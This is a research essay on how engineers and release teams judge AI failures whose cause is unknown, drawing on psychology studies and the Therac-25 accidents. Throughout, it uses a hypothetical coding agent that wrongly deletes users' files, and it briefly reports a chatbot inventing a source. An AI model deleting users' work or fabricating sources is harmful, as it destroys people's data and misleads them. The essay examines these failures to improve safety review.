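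So a reviewer who finds a report on the deletions unsatisfying may still believe the rate it gives, and that belief matters more to a release decision than whether the report is satisfying. The risk is that the reviewer takes "we do not know why this happens" as a reason to doubt that it happens. The experiments did not test whether people make this mistake.

They did test the effect of merely asserting that a mechanism exists. Some participants read that raising twins might affect how people process patterns and "eventually lead to" better detection of tsunamis, without learning how. This statement made no significant difference in one experiment, but it raised ratings of explanations by 0.66 points in the second and 0.50 in the third. An engineer who writes that the deletions are "probably a context-handling issue" may therefore make the incident report more satisfying without having found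 anything out. The effect seems to be limited, since a full mechanism raised ratings by another 1.57 points in the third experiment.

People may also have a good reason to care about mechanisms. In a later experiment, information about a mechanism helped people generalise to distant cases more than information about covariation did. Similarly, knowing the trigger helped the engineers forecast the agent's overwrites.

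### General claims and single cases

People's preference for mechanisms weakens, and can reverse, when they evaluate a general claim. In *Statistical and Mechanistic Information in Evaluating Causal Claims*, Johnson and Keil (2017) asked people which evidence would most help them decide whether a causal statement was true. For the claim that eating polar bear liver makes a person dizzy, they could choose data on how often people get dizzy with and without eating it, an explanation of why it would cause dizziness, or another single case. Other participants evaluated the claim that it had made a particular person, Bill, dizzy.

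| Claim | Chose statistics | Chose a mechanism | Chose another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, first study | 55.3% | 36.8% | 7.9% |
| About one person, first study | 41.6% | 47.5% | 11.0% |
| General, second study | 62.0% | 30.4% | 7.6% |
| About one person, second study | 47.6% | 41.4% | 11.0% |

Each study recruited 80 people online and kept 75 for the analysis. In the second, participants were told that the supposed cause and effect had both occurred, which made the available evidence more relevant to the claims about one person. Participants still preferred statistics for general claims by about two to one.

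This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that people give less weight to failures without a known cause. People seem to want statistics for general questions, such as whether a coding agent is safe enough for a million uses, but to be more drawn to mechanisms for questions about one case, such as whether the agent destroyed a particular customer's work. If these preferences carry over to deployment decisions, a team might weigh an unexplained failure rate sensibly before release, then become absorbed in explaining a single serious incident afterward.

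People's preference also depends on the subject of the claim. For physical systems, participants were about equally likely to choose statistics (47.5%) and mechanisms (46.6%), whereas for biological, psychological and economic claims they leaned towards statistics. Johnson and Keil suggest that people think of physical causes as more deterministic. It is unclear which pattern would hold for AI. Engineers may want a mechanism if they think of a model as a machine with a fault in it, but accept a failure rate if they think of it as more like an organism.

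People also do not always disregard events they cannot explain. In *Dynamic Interpretations of Covariation Data*, Ahn, Marsh and Luhmann describe experiments on "unexplained effects", outcomes that occur when no visible cause is present. In their example, a doctor suspects that a disease can be caused by mercury poisoning, which a blood test can detect, or by a genetic anomaly, which no test can detect. If a patient without mercury poisoning falls ill, the doctor might blame the anomaly. Participants in a similar task rated the hidden cause as stronger when they had seen such cases. In a follow-up, 24 people estimated after every observation how likely it was that the hidden cause was present, and they gave their highest estimates for the unexplained effects.

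These people assumed that an unexplained event had a cause they could not see. That is close to the opposite of neglect, but it could lead to a different mistake. If an engineering team assumes that one hidden fault caused all six deletions, it may stop looking after finding the first of several faults.

Early impressions can also change how people interpret later evidence. Ahn and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw the same observations in different orders. Across the full set, the supposed cause made no difference to the outcome, but participants who saw most of the favourable evidence first judged the cause to be much stronger than those who saw it last. Other researchers have found that the latest evidence counts most, perhaps because their participants had too many hypotheses to keep track of. An engineer with one favourite explanation is more like the participants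 in the first experiment, who had only one cause to judge, and may treat later failures as exceptions.

### When a base rate looks causal

A base rate is how common something is in general, before anyone considers the details of a particular case. In *Causal schemas in judgments under uncertainty* (1980), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed a problem about a taxi that is in an accident at night and leaves the scene. Of the taxis in the city, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that this one was Blue, and the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the taxi was Blue is:

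(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 41%

The median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy, so the typical participant seemed to ignore the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman then changed the problem so that the two companies had about the same number of taxis, but Green taxis were involved in 85% of accidents. The correct answer was still 41%, but the median answer fell to about 60%. They explained the drop by arguing that a high accident rate suggests Green's drivers might be careless, whereas a fleet's size does not suggest any reason for an accident.

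Icek Ajzen had found a similar difference in *Intuitive theories of events and the effects of base-rate information on prediction* (1977). Participants estimated the chance that a student had passed an exam. The pass rate affected their estimates more when it described everyone who took the exam, and so suggested how hard the exam was, than when it described a group that a researcher had deliberately selected to contain mostly passing or mostly failing students.

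These experiments don't directly support the underweighting claim. Nobody told participants why Green taxis had more accidents, but they used the rate anyway because it seemed to describe a tendency of the taxis themselves. The coding agent's 0.3% deletion rate also describes what the agent tends to do, even though the mechanism is unknown. If the results carry over, we should expect people to give that rate at least some weight.

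People might be more likely to neglect a failure rate that describes a wider group than their own system. Suppose that one in five coding agents from all developers had caused serious data loss in its first month. A team could easily think this figure didn't apply to its own product, whose design it knows well. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a similar case in civil engineering. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, but engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction.

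In *The role of causality in judgment under uncertainty* (2007), Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed more generally that people build a small causal model of a situation and then use statistics to fill it in. On this account, people struggle with a statistic that has no clear place in the model. In a standard problem about breast cancer screening, participants are told what percentage of healthy women test positive, but not why. Many then greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer. Participants did better when the problem said that harmless cysts caused the false positives.

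On this account, knowing a cause can help people use a rate correctly, but the improvement may depend on mathematical skill. McNair and Feeney (2015), in *Whose statistical reasoning is facilitated by a causal structure intervention?*, found an improvement only among participants who were good with numbers, and found no overall improvement in their second experiment. Safety engineers probably resemble those participants, so a causal explanation may help them more than it helps most people.

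In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), Jonathan Koehler challenged the idea that people routinely ignore base rates. He argued that base rates almost always have some influence, and that how much depends on the task and on how the information is presented. He also pointed out that outside the laboratory it is often unclear which base rate applies, so people may be right to give less weight to a published figure. Both points seem relevant to AI. A team can reasonably ask whether a 0.3% failure rate in a test will hold in use, and an experiment that tells participants to take a single rate as given cannot show how well the team will answer that question.

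### All other problems

The strongest experimental evidence for neglect concerns unlisted causes. To work out how a system might fail, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

In one experiment, college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, such as vandalism, plus a final branch for all other problems. Other students saw the tree with three of the named branches removed. Both groups estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged on each branch. In the shorter tree, failures from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", so the share for that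 branch should have increased by their full share.

It increased by much less, according to the figures that Slovic and colleagues restate. The experimenters also repeated part of the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
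| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Participants assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. In the first comparison, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although nothing about batteries had changed. This experiment therefore supports both halves of the hypothesis, because people gave too little weight to the unnamed causes and too much to the named ones.

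Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, which seems slightly harsh. Students who saw the full tree assigned 39.0 percentage points to the three branches missing from the shortened tree. Students who saw the shortened tree moved only 6.2 of those points, or 16%, to "other". The mechanics moved 15.5 of 38.1 points, or 41%, which is noticeably better but still less than half. With only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, the difference between mechanics and students could be partly due to chance.

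*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar benefit from expertise. People who knew more about the subject also failed to adjust fully for missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

A second experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues may matter more for safety decisions. People who saw a shortened tree, with some causes left off, judged a car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. The omissions therefore lowered their estimates of overall failure as well as distorting how they divided failures among causes.

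How far this applies to the coding agent depends on what the team has measured. If it has counted six deletions in 2,000 runs, the bias could affect which causes the engineers blame, but it cannot lower their estimate of the deletion rate unless they disregard the count. A team without a count is more exposed. If it estimates the danger of a new agent by listing the ways the agent could fail and adding up their probabilities, it will probably underestimate the chance of failures it has not thought of. A reporting form with no space for an unknown cause might encourage the same error, because investigators may choose one of the listed causes instead.

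The "other" branch in the experiment stood for ordinary causes missing from the page, such as ignition failure, which a mechanic already knows about. With a new AI system, the missing causes may be ones that nobody yet knows about, so the team cannot recover them by thinking harder. People would probably underestimate these at least as much, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why people leave too little room

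Participants might have given "other" a low share because they assumed that whoever drew the tree was competent and had included all the major causes. Psychologists call this explanation "credibility". If it were correct, participants would have drawn a sensible conclusion from a misleading diagram, and the result would be weak evidence of neglect.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested credibility against two other explanations. One was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A person who does not see the ignition branch may not think of ignition failures. The other was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a dead starter motor might count it as a battery problem if there is no branch for the starting system.

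Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the fault tree seemed, and separately observed how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but the researchers could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to the underestimation where the categories were unclear.

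This makes the original result stronger evidence of a real mistake, though a different one. Participants mostly failed to think of the unnamed causes, rather than considering them and deciding that they mattered less because nobody understood them. A team with six unexplained deletions written at the top of a report does not have that problem, at least while reading the report. It is more likely to overlook the deletions when they appear only in a spreadsheet and the report lists known bugs.

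### Spelling out the causes

Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around findings like these. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

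P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. When someone breaks A down into separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that total support stays the same or rises:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a reviewer is asked how likely the coding agent is to destroy an important file in its first week. The description "a wrong deletion" might have a support of 2, against 8 for no such deletion, which gives a probability of 20%. If the question instead lists duplicate file names, a misread instruction and any other reason as possible causes, and each has a support of 1, the total rises to 3 and the probability to 27%, even though the reviewer has no new evidence.

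In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. The true figure was 92%, so in this case the more detailed question produced a more accurate total.

Doctors show the same effect, even when making judgments in their own field. In *Probability judgment in medicine*, Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) described a woman with abdominal pain to physicians and asked them how likely various diagnoses were. One group saw two named diagnoses and a category for everything else, and gave that category an average of 50%. Another group also saw some of the other diagnoses by name, which raised the combined estimate for everything beyond the first two to 69%.

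A longer description can also make an event seem less likely. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that adding unusual examples to a description could lower people's probability judgments. A person who hears "disease" may think of heart disease and cancer, but someone who hears a list of rarer illnesses followed by "or any other disease" may focus on the rare ones. So a report that lists only unusual ways for the agent to delete a file could make deletion seem less likely than a report that lists none.

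Support theory comes closer than the work on mechanisms to explaining why people might give too little weight to an unexplained failure. It also predicts that a team could correct this without finding the true cause, perhaps just by listing several plausible causes, even if most are wrong. But the theory is about how people estimate uncertain probabilities, and it is much less clear that listing causes would change how they view a failure rate they have already measured.

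### Engineers judging software

The evidence on whether experts avoid these errors is uneven. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. This suggests that the engineers were too sure of their understanding, though the evidence is weaker than misses on seven different embankments would be, since the one they all judged may have been unusual.

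*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) considers what psychological research means for people who assess safety-critical software. Strigini expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding design errors, because they have learned to recognise the signs of a fault. They may be less reliable at estimating the probability of a rare failure, which requires them to count and combine evidence correctly. In tasks that call for conscious analysis, experts seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. An engineer who is good at finding faults may therefore still misjudge how much weight to give an unexplained failure rate.

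Strigini acknowledges that the review draws mainly on research that takes a pessimistic view of human judgment, and that it is difficult to apply small experiments to particular experts. The studies still refute the idea that intuitive judgments about probability can generally be trusted. Strigini recommends examining both the expert and the problem before relying on such a judgment.

Strigini argues that experts need experience with many similar problems, feedback on their answers and informative evidence to develop good intuitive judgment. An engineer who says that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours has almost certainly never been able to check such a prediction. The developer of the coding agent has a better chance to learn, because wrong deletions are common enough to count. If the team records its forecast before release and counts the wrong deletions afterwards, it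 can find out whether it tends to underestimate the failures it cannot explain.

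## Do stories of failure move people more than failure statistics?

Most people who judge an AI system's failures hear about them secondhand, either as a number, such as 6 wrong deletions in 2,000 runs, or as a story, such as a student who lost a thesis the night before the deadline. Researchers who study risk communication have often compared the two. Their work is only indirect evidence on the hypothesis, because a story need not include a cause. The student may have no idea why the file vanished. Statistics can also describe a failure that engineers understand completely. But an explanation of a failure usually takes the form of a story, so if stories move people more than numbers do, explained failures will often move them more too.

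### Fires, drownings and tornadoes

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied how well Americans could judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. In one experiment, they told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year in the United States and asked them to estimate how many died from each of the other causes. They also counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days.

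| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate (geometric mean) | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 47 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 94 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |

Participants overestimated most rare causes of death and underestimated most common ones, so the fairest comparisons are between causes with similar tolls. Fire and drowning killed the same number of people, but the newspaper reported twice as many deaths from fire, and participants thought fire killed almost twice as many. Across all causes, newspaper coverage helped predict which ones people overestimated relative to others of similar frequency. This does not prove that newspapers distorted people's judgment, because, as Slovic and colleagues point out, the public's sense of what matters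 may also influence what newspapers print.

Warning people about the problem did not help. The researchers showed students 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. One group also read that memorable and well-publicised deaths tend to seem more common than they are. On average, 53.8% of that group's answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52.4% for students who had read no warning. A release committee may likewise gain little from a reminder to beware of vivid cases, and would probably do better with the actual counts.

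The 1978 study is a standard example of stories distorting people's sense of risk, but the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, notes that the original researchers never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently. Pachur ran that test on their data and on two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates were skewed toward dramatic deaths only in the American data. The combined results of the three studies were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates as if it did.

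Apart from the true frequencies, the best predictor of people's estimates was how many cases they could recall among people they knew. They seem to have discounted what they had read in the news, at least when judging which causes were more common. Pachur's analysis does not rule out an effect of the media on how worried people feel. Still, the 1978 study offers only limited support for the claim that a single vivid AI failure makes such failures seem more common.

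### Which kind of evidence persuades

Other experiments give some people a message supported by a story and others the same message supported by statistics, and measure how far each group moves towards the message's conclusion. A consistent advantage for stories would be good evidence for part of the overweighting claim. But the first meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss (1997), combined 15 investigations and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive, with an average correlation of about 0.10. If we picked one reader of each kind of message at random, the reader of the statistics would be the more persuaded about 56% of the time.

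A later meta-analysis of 65 comparisons, with 13,113 participants, found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between stories and statistics. The correlation was 0.016, equivalent to one form persuading about 51% of people and the other 49%. An average this close to zero could mean that the form of evidence hardly matters, or that stories persuade more in some circumstances and statistics in others.

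Freling, Yang and colleagues argue for the second interpretation in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (2020). In their meta-analysis of 61 papers, stories had more influence than statistics when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the issue affected the participants themselves. Statistics had more influence in the opposite cases, including when the issue affected other people.

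An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), suggests that a decision's importance is not enough to produce this pattern. The researchers asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. One had better customer satisfaction ratings, but a colleague's experience favoured the other. Making people more involved in the decision could weaken the influence of the colleague's story, but strengthened it when they also felt vulnerable.

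These results suggest that a team deciding whether to release the coding agent would listen to the statistics, because the likely harm is lost work and it falls on customers. A team assessing a medical chatbot that its members' families use might be more easily swayed by a single bad case. Anecdotes can still sway people in professional settings, though. Giberson's *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win* describes an accounting study in which anecdotes influenced decisions even alongside more informative statistics. Prompting people to think scientifically reduced the effect, as did encouraging them to come up with counterarguments.

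The answer also depends on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what they intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) similarly found that stories raised both perceived risk and the intention to act. A reviewer could therefore accept that the agent deletes the wrong file in 0.3% of runs and still press harder for action on a less common failure that came with a story. A release decision is closer to an intention than to a belief, so the effect of stories on intentions is probably the finding in this literature that most favours the hypothesis. But these studies mostly measured intentions about people's own behaviour, such as getting a vaccination or saving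 energy, and stories may not affect a reviewer's vote on a product in the same way.

### A day later

Statistics may also lose an early advantage because people forget them. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured people's beliefs immediately after they received information and again a day later. Statistics moved beliefs more at first, but 73% of their effect was gone by the next day, compared with 32% for stories. At those rates, a statistic would need about two and a half times a story's initial effect to match it a day later.

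This could lead reviewers to neglect a failure rate even if no one doubts it. They might read about the six deletions on Monday and take them seriously, but by Thursday's meeting remember mainly the overwrites, which came with an explanation involving long sessions and an out-of-date copy. If so, the problem is easy to fix by presenting the figures again at the meeting.

A false story may be harder to correct than a false statistic. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs formed after false stories than in those formed after false numbers, even though the story-based beliefs were further from the rational answer. The effect seems to have been present even among people who said the story had not influenced them. An engineer's first guess about a failure might well influence colleagues in a similar way. However, the stories in this research did not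 explain technical faults, and engineers can test a guess in ways the participants could not.

### When ignorance is frightening

Research on hazards provides the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because people are sometimes more afraid of a danger when nobody understands it. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new each one was, how controllable, and how well scientists understood it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and two underlying factors accounted for most of the pattern.

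Slovic called one of the two factors "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on this factor if it is new, people cannot observe it, its effects are delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed know much about it. The other factor, "dread risk", combines dread with lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of harms and benefits. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both factors, microwave ovens only on unknown risk, and handguns only on dread risk.

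Dread was much more strongly connected than the unknown-risk factor to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. So the unknown-risk factor does not show that ignorance is frightening by itself. Lennart Sjöberg was more critical. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he argued that this type of model explains only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk.

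People's lack of understanding of a technology may matter more after it has failed. Slovic argued that people can treat an accident as a sign of what else might happen. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and public opposition that cost the industry a huge amount of money. People took it as evidence that the experts did not have the technology under control. If an AI system's unexplained failure has the same effect, the public may give it far more weight than the failure rate alone would justify.

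That reaction may be reasonable, because a failure that surprises the engineers is evidence about how well they understand the system, and so about failures they have not yet seen. But public concern can also go beyond the evidence. Slovic and colleagues describe how molecular biologists in the 1970s raised the possibility that genetically altered organisms might escape from laboratories. The public first praised them for acting responsibly. As the discussion went on, people forgot that the danger was hypothetical, and some turned against the scientists.

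### A bet on an unknown urn

Economists have studied a related preference, ambiguity aversion, in which people avoid a bet because they do not know the odds. The classic example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each red or black, but you do not know how many are red. If drawing a red ball wins $100, most people choose to draw from urn A. If the prize is for a black ball instead, most people still choose urn A.

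No single estimate of what is in urn B can justify both choices. Let p be the probability of drawing red from urn B. Someone who strictly prefers urn A when betting on red should believe that

p < 0.5

and someone who strictly prefers urn A when betting on black should believe that

1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5

They cannot both be true. People seem to be avoiding uncertainty about the odds, even when that means giving up an equally good bet.

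The same preference could make a team more cautious about an AI system. Suppose one agent is known to delete a file in 0.3% of uses, and another is equally likely to have a rate of 0.1% or 0.5%. Each would delete an average of 3,000 files in a million uses, but an ambiguity-averse team would prefer the first agent. The team would be giving the uncertain rate more weight than the expected number of failures justifies, rather than neglecting it.

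But an unknown cause is different from an unknown probability. You can know that half of the balls in urn A are red without knowing who filled it or why. The coding agent's measured deletion rate is like urn A, while its rate in real use is more like urn B. Ellsberg's result therefore suggests extra caution about applying an unexplained rate to new conditions, but it has little bearing on how people treat the measured rate itself.

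Ellsberg's example involves winning money, but failures are losses. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther (1989) asked economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance. When a loss was unlikely, they set higher prices if its probability was also ambiguous. The effect weakened as losses became more likely, and people pricing as insurers were more averse to ambiguity than those pricing as customers. This gives some hope that professionals will take rare, poorly understood failures seriously, though actuaries expect to pay for the losses they misjudge and software developers may not have to.

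Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann found a less consistent pattern in *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018). In experiments with more than 500 participants, people avoided ambiguity when betting on moderately likely gains, but were mostly neutral towards it or even preferred it when the bets involved losses or lower probabilities. Decision makers therefore may not be cautious about a failure simply because they are uncertain about it.

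### Alarm or dismissal

An unknown cause seems most likely to alarm people when they already dread the outcome. An unexplained death after a chatbot's medical advice could easily frighten people in a way that an unexplained spreadsheet error would not. Most of the coding agent's deletions are closer to the spreadsheet error. If safety teams do neglect unexplained failure rates, they probably do so with failures like these, which are dull individually and do significant harm only in total.

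Who bears the harm also seems to matter. Work by Freling and colleagues suggests that people rely more on vivid cases when they feel personally exposed, and a case that nobody can explain may alarm them. A team judging a risk to strangers is calmer. That could help it use the statistics properly, but it also removes some of the fear that might have kept an unexplained failure on the agenda.

Slovic found that college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgments closely followed the expected number of deaths per year, and qualities such as dread and unfamiliarity had little effect on them. This is how someone using the expected-harm formula should judge a hazard with a long record. But a new AI system may have little record, and an expert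 who waits for harm to show up in the statistics could be too relaxed about an unexplained failure. Expertise also did not fully prevent mechanics from overlooking the missing branches of a fault tree.

Reproducibility may be the most important condition for engineers, who find it hard to work on a failure they cannot repeat. Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works for Me!*, examined six repositories of bug reports and found that developers had marked about 17% as non-reproducible. Those reports stayed active about three months longer than others, so developers did not simply discard them. Still, a label such as "works for me" makes it easy to close a report without deciding whether the failure was real. Reproducing a failure is harder with AI models, because the same request can produce different results each time. If a deletion occurs in 0.3% of runs, an engineer who repeats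 the original conditions 100 times has a 74% chance of never seeing one.

### Explaining an AI error

Recent experiments on errors by AI systems and robots mostly test whether explaining an error restores trust. If it does, the explanation makes the failure count for less, whereas the overweighting claim predicts that explained failures will count for more.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot programmed to fail. It sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip one. It then carried on in silence, apologised that something might have gone wrong, or apologised and named the fault. When it named a placement or grip fault, it also corrected it.

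For those two failures, participants trusted the robot significantly more after either apology than after silence. Naming the fault, and even fixing it, did not raise trust significantly more than the vague apology did. When the robot froze, its reaction made no significant difference to trust. With only 54 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the explanation, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which detailed explanations worked better than generic ones. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that knowing the cause of a failure greatly changes how people respond to it. Much of the benefit of apologizing seems to come from admitting the failure.

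In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made an error, and asked them to choose between two apologies. Overall, they preferred apologies that explained the error to those that expressed sympathy or just said sorry. When the chatbot had steered a woman towards stereotypically female careers, though, they preferred sympathy, and some saw blaming the training data as an excuse. When it had invented a source, they had no clear preference. The explanation there was that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. That is true of almost any chatbot error, so it explains little about this one.

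Participants were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it invented a source than after it gave a reservation time in the wrong time zone. How angry they expected to be and whether they would stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly between the two errors. They may have trusted it less after the invented source because a time-zone mistake is easy to understand and watch out for, while an invented source could turn up anywhere. If so, people were giving more weight to the error they understood less. But the two errors differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

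The content of an explanation also matters. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results from research on how robots can regain trust, including a study in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors. Ashktorab and colleagues cite contrary research, in which accepting responsibility, for example by citing a failed internal module, preserved trust better than shifting blame. Neither result shows that people can tell a true explanation from a convenient one. A developer who blames a failure on a customer's unusual setup might therefore restore unwarranted trust in the system.

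Familiarity with a failure can reassure people even without an explanation. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants gave 365 ratings of ways in which AI agents can fail. They rated failures they had experienced as less severe than those they had only read about, and with those they had experienced, they were more willing to delegate similar work in future. Some of this may be selection, since people who tolerate errors probably use agents more and so run into more errors. But developers who use their own coding agent every day may come to regard an occasional wrong deletion as normal long before anyone has found out why it happens.

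## How have other safety-critical fields handled failures they could not explain?

Engineers and doctors have often had to decide whether to keep using a machine or treatment before anyone knew why it had harmed people. Unlike the experiments on judgment, the records of those decisions show what professionals did and what happened next. But the records are not a fair sample, because investigators write long reports about decisions that ended badly and seldom write about unexplained faults that teams set aside without consequence.

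### A microswitch in Hamilton

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, so a rotating turntable had to put the right equipment between the beam and the patient. AECL's previous model had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against mistakes, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

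The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine stopped in the same way four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

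AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected that one of the three microswitches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer had briefly failed. Its engineers simulated such an error and found that a single wrong signal could make the computer register the wrong position. This was a real weakness in the design, but tests of the switch itself were inconclusive, and nothing showed that a switch failure had caused the overdose. AECL changed the design so that the computer could tolerate the failure of any one switch. It told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000), but it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause.

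The 100,000-fold improvement referred to the new way of sensing the turntable, but at least one hospital took it to describe the safety of the machine. In December 1985, about three months after AECL modified the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, a patient there developed red stripes on her hip. The staff considered several causes and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have produced the injury, and the hospital attributed it to "cause unknown". After another overdose there a year later, the hospital's physicist cited the claimed improvement and wrote that "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

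A professional recorded that the staff had ruled out the machine as the cause of a new injury because of a number based on an unconfirmed explanation. This record is unusually direct evidence for the overweighting claim.

The events that followed at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, are closer to neglect of an unexplained failure. In March 1986 a patient felt a jolt and a burning sensation as the machine displayed "Malfunction 54". Two AECL engineers spent a day trying and failing to reproduce the message, and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical problem, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. On 11 April it overdosed a second patient. Both men died. The centre's decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight. Its physicist says AECL had told him it knew of no other overdoses. He had seen only one unexplained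 injury in two years and more than 500 patients, so he could not see the pattern that AECL could have seen.

The physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It occurred when an operator switched from X-rays to electrons and finished editing within about eight seconds. The software then moved the turntable for electrons but left the beam set for X-rays. The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 came from a different software fault. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero, and because the counter could only go up to 255, it returned to zero every 256th time.

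| Overdose | First explanation | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | AECL said the suspected fault was impossible | Never established |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | Faulty microswitch | Never established, probably software |
| Yakima, December 1985 | "Cause unknown" | Never established |
| Tyler, March 1986 | Electric shock | Fast editing |
| Tyler, April 1986 | None needed, because Hager reproduced it | Fast editing |
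| Yakima, January 1987 | Unclear until AECL checked the software | Counter returning to zero |

Even if AECL had been right about the microswitch, its repair would not have fixed the two software faults. The fault tree in its original 1983 safety analysis also left out programming errors, and it gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion without justification. AECL had drawn this tree itself, whereas the mechanics in the car experiment overlooked branches missing from a tree that someone else had drawn.

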